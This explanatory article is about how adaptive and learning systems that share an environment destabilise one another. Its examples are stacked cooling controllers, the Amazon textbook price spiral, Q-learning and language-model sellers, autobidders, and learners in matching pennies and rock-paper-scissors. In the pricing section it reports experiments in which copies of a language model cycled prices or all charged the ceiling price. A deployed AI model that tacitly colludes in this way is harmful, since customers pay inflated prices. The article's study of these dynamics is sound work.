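# Instability among learning systems that share an environment, and why its causes are hard to trace

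## How stable systems become unstable together

Many programs now adjust their behavior to what they observe. Pricing software reacts to sales, navigation apps to traffic, trading programs to share prices, and language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks using a model like the ones behind ChatGPT) to one another's messages. When several of these programs act on the same market, road or computer network, each one changes what the others observe. The group can then swing back and forth, jam or collapse, even though every program in it works as its makers intended and would be stable by itself. Most of the explanation comes from control theory, the engineering study of how to hold a machine or process at a desired state, and multi-agent learning, the branch of AI research that studies several programs learning at once.

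A *learning system* is a program that changes how it acts based on the results of its actions, such as a video site's recommender that shows more of what viewers watched to the end. An *adaptive system* is anything that adjusts its actions to what it observes, whether by learning or by a fixed rule. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees is adaptive, but it doesn't learn because it never changes that rule.

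A *shared environment* is whatever several systems both observe and change. A road is one, since every driver watches the traffic and is also part of it. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, describes how information passes between drivers on a busy highway. Drivers signal with indicators and horns, but they learn most from how the other cars move, so the road also carries information between them. Some of these indirect links are "hidden channels", which the sender does not know about and the designers left out of their models. In the same way, a price or a server queue can link two programs that never exchange a message.

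### Two controllers and one error

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output returns to it as input, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The *loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. A cough into the microphone fades away if the gain is below 1 and grows into a howl if it is above 1. Engineers build feedback loops on purpose because a system that measures its own error can correct it. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, gives thermostats and cruise control as everyday examples. It calls a loop stable when bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, and it warns that feedback can itself cause instability.

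Suppose an office is x degrees too warm and an air-conditioning controller removes a fraction k of the error at each step. After one step, the error is x − kx, or (1 − k)x. If k = 1.2, the controller removes 120% of the error, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. An error of 1 degree becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008. The room overshoots, but each overshoot is a fifth of the one before, so the controller would pass a test.

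Now someone installs a second, identical unit in the same room. Neither unit has information about the other. Each measures the same x and removes 1.2x, exactly as it did in the test, so the error becomes x − 2.4x = −1.4x. One degree too warm turns into 1.4 degrees too cold, then 1.96 too warm, then 2.74 too cold, and after ten steps the error is nearly 29 degrees.

With n such controllers, the multiplier is 1 − nk. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which for positive k means nk must be below 2. At nk = 2, the error keeps changing sign without growing or shrinking. This condition depends on the whole group, so no single controller can check it without knowing n. With gentler controllers, where k = 0.3, six give a multiplier of −0.8 and the room settles, but adding a seventh makes the multiplier −1.1 and the swings grow. All seven controllers are identical, and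 removing any one of them would stop the growth. This begins to explain why people find it hard to identify the cause of such failures.

The two controllers need not adjust the same thing. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, imagined a company that rents two servers from a cloud provider. Once a minute, the company's load balancer, a program that divides incoming requests among servers, moves traffic away from whichever server was slower. Without the company's knowledge, the provider runs a power saver that also acts once a minute, speeding up busy processors and slowing down idle ones. Suppose server 1 has slightly too much work. The balancer takes some away while the power saver makes the server faster. Either step alone would have evened things out. Together they leave server 1 with more spare capacity than it had excess load a minute earlier, so both programs reverse themselves,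 more strongly this time. Before long all the traffic is swinging between the servers, and together they handle only as much as one could. Ford admitted that the example was perhaps contrived and that engineers might well catch the fault in testing. But it gives a believable reason why nobody would know the value of n in the arithmetic, since the two control loops belong to different firms.

*Delay*, the time between an action and the moment its effect shows in what the systems observe, makes instability worse. Someone whose shower is slow to warm may turn the tap too far because they keep correcting an error that their earlier corrections have already dealt with. Users of a shared resource can overcorrect collectively in the same way. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) studied computing systems with no one in charge, where out-of-date status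 reports lead to wasteful swings in use although each decision is locally reasonable. For example, everyone goes to the server that was free a moment ago. They proposed giving the agents selected misinformation as a remedy.

### Equilibria, cycles, chaos and cascades

An *equilibrium* is a state that the systems stay in once they reach it, unless something disturbs them. Two supermarket queues of equal length are in equilibrium because no shopper gains by changing lanes. In the air-conditioning example, the equilibrium is zero error with either one controller or two, but with two the system no longer tends to return to it. An analyst who calculates only the equilibrium will therefore miss the instability.

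Unlike the swings in the arithmetic, real swings do not grow for ever. A server cannot receive more than all of the traffic, and a cooling unit has a top speed. When swings reach such limits, growth often gives way to a *limit cycle*, a repeating oscillation that the system settles into from nearby states. In a house with a thermostat, for example, the temperature climbs until the boiler cuts out, falls until it cuts in, and returns to the same rhythm after someone opens a window for a minute. Limit cycles and chaos both require a non-linear system, meaning one whose response is not simply proportional to the disturbance.

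*Chaos* is motion that follows exact rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that long-range prediction fails. Weather is an everyday example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity in 1963 in a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) concludes from it that there is a limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach, however accurate the initial data are. The usual measure of the sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby paths separate. If it is a positive number λ, a small gap grows roughly as e^(λt) over a time t, until it is no longer small. Suppose the gap doubles every step. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the gap by 1,024. This limited predictability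 distinguishes chaos from random noise, and also from a limit cycle, which repeats and so can be predicted after a few swings.

A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because each part's response overloads or misleads the next. When an accident closes a motorway, drivers turn off onto the side roads, which jam and block the ambulance. In computer services, programs that receive no timely answer resend their requests, which slows the server further and causes more resending. The failure can outlast whatever started it. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes this type from ordinary crashes because no component has to be permanently broken. Feedback loops running through components that each work correctly keep the failure going.

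### Fixed controllers and moving strategies

Control theory takes the controllers as given. In the office example, k is a setting, x is the variable that changes, and the engineer asks how much gain and delay the loop can tolerate. In multi-agent learning, the rule of behaviour can change too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by more than forty researchers, describes this difference. It treats a group of agents as a non-linear dynamical system, a set of equations that govern how some variables change over time. If the agents have fixed strategies (rules for choosing actions), the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents adapt, their strategies are also variables, and a learning rule with its own settings changes them.

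One of those settings is the *learning rate*, which determines how much a learning system changes its behaviour in response to one observation. It does the same job as k. Suppose two programs each choose how many units to order, and the correct total is 100. Both see only the excess x, and each learns by gradient descent, changing its own order in the direction that reduces the penalty x²/2. The slope of that penalty with respect to either order is x, so each program lowers its order by kx, where k is now the learning rate. The excess becomes (1 − 2k)x. A programmer who tests one learner alone will find that every learning rate below 2 is safe, but the limit drops to 1 when a second learner of the same kind is added.

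Beyond this simple case the two fields differ, because learners with different aims can fail to settle whatever their learning rate, or can keep circling an equilibrium without reaching it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner provably converges to the best policy, but several learning together can cycle endlessly when their interests partly conflict.

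Each field also has a weakness when applied to real deployments. As Ford observed, most methods in control theory assume a master architect who can control or at least describe every loop, but cloud companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Research on multi-agent learning does not assume an architect, but Hammond and colleagues concede that it has mostly dealt with small, abstract games and simple algorithms.

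The kind of adjustment a system makes also matters. Some systems update by training, in which new data permanently change the program's stored parameters. Others adapt within a context. A language model with frozen parameters will still act differently after reading an error message or another agent's proposal, but only until that text is gone. Both count as learning systems here, the first over weeks and the second perhaps over minutes. The office cooling units do neither and follow fixed rules, like a program that sells a share when its price falls below a set level. Hammond and colleagues would call them non-adaptive because their strategies do not change, even though their actions respond to every reading.

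These cases are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A lower learning rate can calm systems that train on each other's output, but it has no effect on a group of frozen language models in conversation, where the remedy must be to change what they read and when. Evidence about one case may also not apply to another. A theorem about Q-learners is of little use to an engineer working on trading programs with fixed thresholds, and the stock-market crash of May 2010 does not prove that learning is dangerous if the programs involved were not learning.

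### From emergent misbehaviour to destabilising dynamics

Computer scientists knew parts of this long before there were language models. Kopetz and colleagues credit Huberman and Hogg, in 1988, and Parunak and VanderBok, in 1997, with the observation that variable delays play a key part in such failures. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, published in 2006, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul wrote that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components. He grouped the unwanted cases under the name emergent misbehaviour. His examples included London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed under walkers who were adjusting their steps to the sway, and the capture effect in Ethernet, an early standard for local networks. When two machines on an Ethernet cable transmit at once, both wait for a random time and try again. The machine that gets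 through first goes back to a short waiting time while the other's grows longer, so the winner tends to win again and hog the cable, even though both machines follow the rules.

Mogul offered a research programme rather than experiments. It would classify the misbehaviours and their causes, then develop ways to detect, diagnose, predict, reduce and test for them. Some doubted that this was a new subject. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of comments by students in a Brown University seminar, objected that somebody writes the software and generally has a view of the whole, so a failure to foresee its behaviour is just a bug. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, similarly suspected that the word "emergent" might be "more glitter than substance", since a property counts as emergent until someone explains it. But Rushby also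 showed why careful work on the parts can fall short. Engineers may verify that A and B together have one property and that A and C together have another, yet miss some behaviour of C that disrupts the interaction between A and B, so that the assembly fails even though all three components are correct.

Gomez's objection is sound for a system with one architect. It is much weaker when the components belong to competing firms, as in Ford's cloud, and weaker still when they keep learning after release, because then there is no finished design for anyone to see.

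In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that raise the risk from groups of advanced AI agents. They included feedback loops, cycles, chaos, sudden shifts in a system's overall behaviour after a small change in conditions, and the trouble learners have when the behaviour of others drifts from what the learners trained on. They cited theoretical work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learners rises, but said that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet seen such dynamics in frontier AI systems.

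Results from 2026 qualify that remark but do not quite overturn it. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports regions of extreme sensitivity inside single language models, where the computer's rounding of numbers is enough to change the output. This is a kind of chaos, but it does not come from interaction. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) is more relevant because it studies committees of language models. Experimenters could induce instability in these committees, and it persisted when they removed randomness from the models' execution. The paper states that this is not a formal proof of chaos.

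Such a proof would be hard to get. Hammond and colleagues note that chaos has a rigorous definition only for deterministic systems. Language models in ordinary use pick their words partly at random, so two runs may diverge through chance alone. With the randomness switched off, two runs may produce the same transcript, but *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that an exact replay shows only that the same start leads to the same end. To learn whether a group is sensitive to small differences, an experimenter has to change the start slightly and run the group again.

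## Pricing and bidding programs that react to one another

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, one at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95. Eisen monitored the prices until he had worked out the rules behind them, which he described in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's.

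Eisen could think of a sensible motive for each seller. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to offer it at a slightly lower price than anyone else. He guessed that Bordeebook did not have the book. It had a long record of good ratings to attract buyers, but it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed. If bordeebook had stayed at $100, profnath would have gone to $99.83 and stayed there, and if profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have charged $127.06 indefinitely. Together the two rules form a loop that multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so each round added nearly 27%. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93, which is 10.78 times its price on the first day. That increase takes ln 10.78 / ln 1.2684 = 10 rounds, or about ten days at profnath's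 pace. The multiplier here is positive, so the price keeps rising, whereas in the office with two cooling units it was negative and the error changed sign at every step.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath had resumed its old rule, the price would have passed $23.7 million again after 51 rounds.

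Although only bordeebook's multiplier was above 1, a change to either seller's rule could have stopped the growth. Bordeebook would have had to cut its markup to less than 0.2%, which would have defeated the markup's purpose, or profnath would have had to price at least 21.3% below its rival. A ceiling on either price would have been simpler, but neither seller had set one low enough to prevent the runaway prices.

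### Undercutting and resetting

If two sellers both used profnath's rule, the price would fall instead of rising. Their loop gain would be 0.9983 squared, or about 0.9966, so each round would lower the price by about a third of a percent until it reached one seller's minimum.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that firms drop their prices by 16.93% when they start to use automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fall by 9.67%. The companies that sell the tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow, as they often do. When a seller adopts such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rise by 11.4%.

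Prices fall in a long run of small cuts, jump, and then start falling again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. The jump comes when prices reach the minimum, much as a thermostat turns on the boiler when a house cools to a set temperature. According to the study, cycling is still relatively rare, even among products for which at least one merchant uses a repricing tool.

These resets are a commercial product that people designed to escape price wars, so they are poor evidence about learning. It is unclear how many repricing tools learn at all. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of repricing companies describe their own algorithms as self-learning. But Bramante tested off-the-shelf repricers in an online marketplace and found that they were often less sophisticated than expected.

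### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most research on learned price cycles uses Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps its running estimates in a table, with one number for the long-run earnings of each action in each situation. After every try, the program blends the old estimate with the latest evidence:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest evidence

Here α is the learning rate. If the estimate for charging 50 cents is 10, the latest evidence suggests 14 and α is 0.3, the new estimate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2. The evidence includes both the profit just earned and the estimated value of the situation that follows, so a Q-learner can learn that a price cut that raises profit now leads to retaliation later. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to learn about the others.

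The guarantee that a lone Q-learner converges also covers a seller whose rival keeps to a fixed strategy. The proof requires the environment's rules to stay the same, so that charging 50 cents today has the same prospects as it had last month. A rival that learns breaks this condition. Suppose 50 cents does well because the rival responds by charging 60. The rival then learns that 49 cents would win every customer, and switches. The first seller's estimate is now based on the rival's old behaviour, and by the time new evidence has corrected it, the rival may have changed its price again.

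With no theorem to rely on, the economist Timo Klein (2018) used simulation in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*. Two Q-learners sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce, and take turns setting a price between 0 and 1 based only on the other's current price. The seller with the lower price, p, gets all the demand, 1 − p units. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the demand. A monopolist would charge 0.5. Klein ran this game 1,000 times for 500,000 periods each. The share of random moves fell from 100% at the start to 0.1% halfway through and 0.0001% at the end.

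With seven possible prices, 667 of the runs ended at a fixed price that neither seller could gain by changing, and 241 of those gave the sellers the full monopoly profit. In the other 333, the price generally fell gradually and then jumped. With 25 possible prices, almost no run reached an equilibrium, and runs usually ended in cycles. Within each run, the same seller always made the costly jump back up, while the other waited and then undercut it. The seller that waited was playing its best reply and earned more than the one that jumped, which could have done better with another strategy but had not learned one.

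By then the programs had almost stopped experimenting, so their strategies had largely settled and only the prices kept cycling. If learners never stop experimenting, even their strategies may not settle. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studied such learners in games where they compete for routes that slow down with use. It reports cycles in these games and suggests that the same would happen among sellers, but leaves this as an open question.

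It is doubtful how much of this applies to real shops. If one of Klein's periods lasted an hour, a run would take 57 years. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Klein presented the method as a proof of concept and thought it unlikely that anyone prices with Q-learning alone, though he noted that a firm could train its program in a simulator first. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero gave the same kind of sellers uncertain costs and found that fixed prices and cycles both survived modest uncertainty, but only price wars remained as the uncertainty grew.

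### Language models as sellers

The objection about time is much weaker for language models, which are already trained and adapt to what they read. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put them in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. The price ceiling was 0.36, and full competition would lower the price to about 0.11. Conventional learners mostly ended up near the competitive price, but markets of learners that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach it. The language models produced recognisable patterns within 300 periods.

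In one run, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash read the raw price history and each set a price every period. The market price repeatedly fell towards the competitive level and then jumped back up. With four copies, early attempts at a high price also failed, but from period 74 all four charged the ceiling price. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, so the number of sellers may not have caused the difference.

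They also paired a model given its rival's prices with one given only its own sales and profits. In a cycle they call "anchor-and-harvest", the first kept returning to a high price, the second followed at a lower one, and the first occasionally undercut it to win customers back. The less informed seller took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods. When both models were given each other's prices, the cycle disappeared. Both stayed at or just below the ceiling, and the average market price was 0.356 instead of 0.26. These were also single runs. The evidence is firmer for a market with differentiated products, where five runs per condition showed that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the sellers' markup over the competitive price. A seller's choice of what data to give the model can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and someone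 who audits only the model and its prompt will miss it.

### Telling a cycle from ordinary competition

Prices also fall and jump for ordinary reasons, such as a supplier's new price list. The four established tests that *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* formalises check for asymmetry: whether falls last longer than rises, whether the average rise is bigger than the average cut, whether the median change is negative, and whether large increases are common. In the published version, Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2024) compared these and six newer methods on prices from petrol stations in Germany and two Australian states. Most methods worked well on the Australian data, but only a few detected the subtler German cycles. The choice of method also determined whether cycles appeared to go with higher or lower markups, so a finding that cycles hurt customers, or that they don't, may reflect the test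 more than the market.

Even a clear price cycle does not prove tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Klein used a cycle as his *competitive* benchmark. In the seven-price game, sellers who undercut one another all the way down before resetting earn about 0.061 each per period, roughly half of the 0.125 they would get by sharing the monopoly profit. Average prices and profits are therefore more informative than the shape of the price path. An experiment is more informative still. In the 241 monopoly-profit runs, Klein forced one seller to cut its price. The other responded with cuts of its own, the first lost more than it had gained, and prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods. A regulator could run the same test with access to the programs, but not with only a record of prices.

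*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* argues that cycles with high average prices are evidence that the designers colluded over the settings, because programmers who each tuned a Q-learner purely for their own profit would not arrive at settings that favor cycles. This seems too strong as a general rule. The language models cycled at high prices although nobody had tuned a learning rate, and a repricing company can sell a resetting strategy to one merchant without consulting the others. The argument has some force against the simulations themselves, because they commit the competitors to the same algorithm, as *Artificial Collusion* points out.

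### Bidding programs with a target to meet

Advertising auctions connect programs more tightly, because one program's bid can directly set what another pays. An advertiser states a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each, and an *autobidder* turns the goal into bids. The usual model is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In this auction, a buyer who wants the most value minus cost does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because bidding higher can only add items that cost more than they are worth.

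A target changes this, as a small example in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two items worth $8 in total cost $7, and a third, worth $7, costs $8. A truthful bidder buys the first two and keeps a surplus of $1. An autobidder told to collect as much value as it can without paying more than the total is worth also buys the third, using the surplus to cover the $1 loss. It gets $15 of value for $15, and can do so by bidding 7/6 of each item's true value.

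In the model, each autobidder controls one number, the multiplier it applies to its values. It raises the multiplier when it is spending less than its target allows and lowers it after overspending. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that with smooth adjustment and very many small items, two such bidders always settle, provided their multipliers stay bounded. Three bidders may not settle. For example, they can form a ring in which bidder 1's bids set the price for bidder 2, bidder 2's for bidder 3, and bidder 3's for bidder 1. If bidder 1 bids higher, bidder 2 overspends and has to bid lower. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids higher, which makes bidder 1 overspend and bid lower. Bidder 1's increase has led to a decrease, and the next round of reactions leads it to increase its bids again.

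An engineer can predict much of how a ring of bidders will behave by counting its reversals, the links where a change in one bidder pushes the next in the opposite direction. If the number is odd, a disturbance returns with its sign flipped, and the bids can oscillate because each bidder takes time to adjust. If the number is even, the disturbance returns with the same sign and reinforces itself. In simulations, a ring of five bidders cycled, while a ring of four settled into alternating high and low multipliers.

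An advertiser might never notice the cycling, because its reports would show the target met on average. The multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, so the average slack over a period T is the multiplier's net change divided by T. If the multiplier stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. Changing the auction so that winners pay their own bids can stop the cycling. Every multiplier in the model then converges to 1, which means advertisers bid truthfully, although applying one multiplier to everything may not be the best strategy in that kind of auction.

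Real programs adjust in steps, and Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, show what large steps can do. They take two bidders and two items. Each bidder values its favourite item at v and the other at 1. If both start with the same multiplier m, each update turns it into

m × e^(η(v − m))

where η is the learning rate. The equilibrium is m = v, and close to it each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηv, which has the same form as the 1 − nk of the cooling units. For v = 2 the bids settle if η is below 1. At η ≈ 1.1 the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3. From about 1.61 upwards the map has an orbit that repeats every three steps, and a theorem that Li and Yorke proved in 1975 shows that any such map is chaotic.

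This example is fragile. It requires the two bidders to start from equal positions, though a related construction does not, and the chaos gives way to a two-step cycle if the programs take the natural precaution of never bidding below true value. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also looked for chaos under smooth adjustment, where step size cannot be the cause. They designed a market whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. They proved that the imitation can be made as close as one likes, but their evidence that it is itself chaotic is numerical. They estimate that a small difference between two starting points doubles about every five units of time.

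Both papers assume that bidders know their values exactly and that the same items are sold repeatedly, so they show what bidding programs can do but not how often live auctions behave this way. Erratic bids in a live auction would not prove that bidding programs were destabilizing one another, either. In another of the 2026 constructions, a single autobidder facing only the auctioneer's minimum prices follows the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, once its learning rate is high enough.

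## Two learners with opposed interests

Sellers in a price war still have a common interest in high prices. In a *zero-sum game*, the players have no common interest, because whatever one wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in a two-player game of this kind has a safe strategy, one that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. The two safe strategies together form an equilibrium. Yet two ordinary learning programs playing such a game against each other may circle the equilibrium forever or move steadily away from it.

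Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a penny if the sides match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. If a player favours one side, the opponent can exploit that, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Let x describe the mismatcher's strategy, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (a fair coin) to 1 (always heads), and let y describe the matcher's in the same way. The matcher's expected winnings are xy. The mismatcher adjusts x to lower xy, and the matcher adjusts y to raise it.

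### A spiral at every learning rate

Suppose both players learn by gradient steps with learning rate η. The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y. If the players move at the same moment, their strategies become

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Ignoring the limits at −1 and 1 for now, the squared distance from it after one step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

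because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 1,000 steps the distance itself has grown by a factor of √(1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 145. In that time the players go round the equilibrium 16 times, and each lap is about 37% wider than the last.

Either learner would do well against a fixed opponent, as would either of the two cooling units in the office. If the matcher held y at 0.2, the mismatcher would lower x until it always showed tails, which is the best reply, and stay there. Gentler controllers let the office's temperature settle, but a lower learning rate doesn't stabilize these learners, because 1 + η² is above 1 for every learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the same 145-fold growth still happens, but takes nearly 100,000 steps.

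The growth disappears when the steps are infinitely small. In continuous time x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, and the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the difference geometrically. Each finite step follows the tangent to the circle, so it always lands slightly outside. The circles are not limit cycles, because they do not attract nearby paths. A small push moves the players to a different circle, where they stay.

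### Competent learners that never settle

The instability might come from the crude learning rule, so much of the theory concerns a better one, *multiplicative weights*, for players who choose at random among several options. After each round, the player multiplies each option's probability by e^(η × payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a matcher and its opponent both show heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns the matcher 0.2 of a penny on average, and tails loses as much. With η = 0.5, the weight of heads becomes 0.6 × e^0.1 = 0.663 and that of tails 0.4 × e^(−0.1) = 0.362. After rescaling, the matcher's probability of showing heads in the next round is 64.7%.

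The usual measure of a learner's competence is its *regret*. This is what the best fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the learner earned. If the opponent showed heads in 60 of 100 rounds, a matcher that always showed heads would have won 20 pence. A matcher that won only 5 pence has a regret of 15, or 0.15 per round. A good learner's regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does, and multiplicative weights achieves this if its learning rate falls over time.

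The rule belongs to a family called *follow the regularised leader*. Each rule in the family adds up what every option would have earned so far, then plays the mix of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, the regulariser, for concentrating on a few options. An entropy penalty, which favours spreading probability widely, gives multiplicative weights, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient learning.

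*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that two such learners can have very low regret and still never settle on fixed strategies. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, played in continuous time, that have an *interior* equilibrium, in which both players use every option with positive probability. From almost every starting point, the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, and so do not converge. This behaviour, called Poincaré recurrence, occurs whichever regulariser each player uses, and also in networks where each player competes with several neighbours. Regret per unit of time nevertheless falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than 1/√t, the best worst-case guarantee for discrete steps.

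The proof rests on a quantity that learning cannot change, as x² + y² was in the simple game. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, it comes down to the product

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

where p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads. This product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. If p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5, it is 0.04 and remains 0.04, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. Nor can either of them end up always showing the same side, since the product would then be zero.

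In the general case, each player contributes one term to the conserved quantity. Each term grows at a rate equal to the player's current earnings minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. When the equilibrium is interior, that strategy earns the same amount whatever the opponent plays, so one player's excess is the other's shortfall. The two terms therefore change by equal and opposite amounts, and their constant sum keeps the paths within bounds. A cloud of starting points, plotted by accumulated payoffs, also keeps its volume as it moves, because the payoffs of a player's options depend only on what the opponent does. Since the cloud keeps its volume and stays in a bounded region, it must eventually overlap its old position, and a theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies recurrence.

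If the game has no interior equilibrium, the quantity falls until the players have almost stopped using the options that appear in no equilibrium. They then cycle among the remaining options. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

Discrete steps make matters worse here too. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that, with discrete steps, learners of this family move away from an interior equilibrium in zero-sum games, whatever their step sizes and even if the steps shrink. Since probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, the learners spiral out towards the edge of that range, where at least one player is almost predictable.

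### From orbits to chaos

In continuous time, matching pennies has only two variables. The motion keeps one quantity constant, which confines it to a closed curve that it repeats predictably. Rock-paper-scissors has four variables, two free probabilities for each player, which is enough for chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors, but only after changing the payoffs for a tie.

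In their version, a tie gives the first player an amount ε and takes the same amount from the second. Their suggested example is two broadcasters competing for one time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same kind of programme, the broadcaster with the better reputation for it wins some viewers. With ε = 0, every path in the simulations was regular. Sato and colleagues list Lyapunov exponents for five starting points, of which three led to chaos with ε = 0.25 and four with ε = 0.5. The largest exponent was about 0.062, so a small gap between paths doubled roughly every 11 units of time. Chaotic and regular paths were so finely interwoven that it was impossible to predict which kind a given starting point would produce. The equilibrium is one third for each move at all three values of ε, so it cannot be used to predict which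 of these games can become chaotic.

Sato and colleagues argued that chaos also makes the failure to converge more believable. A player who can extrapolate can easily exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular cycle, so intelligent players should not stay in such a cycle for long. Chaotic learning is hard to extrapolate. However, *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reported persistent group-level cycles among volunteers playing in a laboratory.

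Even matching pennies becomes chaotic in one sense when the players update in discrete steps. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that under multiplicative weights a small uncertainty about the players' accumulated payoffs grows exponentially. An observer who knows almost exactly how strongly each player favours heads at the start will eventually be unable to predict those preferences.

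These are very small games, and rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, therefore drew games at random, with 50 options for each player. Their learners use multiplicative weights with forgetting. Each option has a running score,

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff

and the player picks it with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). With α = 0 the player remembers everything, and with α = 1 only the latest payoff counts.

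Learning tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, it usually ended in limit cycles or chaos. The most complex chaos came with long memories and moderately opposed payoffs (a correlation of about −0.6). Galla and Farmer said they did not understand why. In the most complex path they plotted, a player left an option almost unused for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then played it in a burst. Total payoffs also alternated between calm and turbulence, much as share prices do.

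Zero-sum games can be the stable ones despite the recurrence theorem, because that theorem is about learners that give all past payoffs equal weight, and forgetting damps the orbit as friction would. Stability depends on the ratio α/β, the strength of forgetting relative to the strength of the response. Pooled data from experiments with people suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which for some games falls in the chaotic region. Galla and Farmer warned, however, that those experiments used games with only a few options. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) finds that the range of settings at which learning converges to a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

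### When the average is good enough

The average play of these learners does converge in zero-sum games. Suppose each player's regret per round has fallen to r. Then the best reply to the opponent's average strategy would have earned at most r more per round than the player actually earned. One player's earnings are the other's losses, so the earnings cancel when the two players' bounds are added. If both now adopted their average strategies, their possible gains from switching to best replies would therefore total at most 2r. This total is the *duality gap*, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

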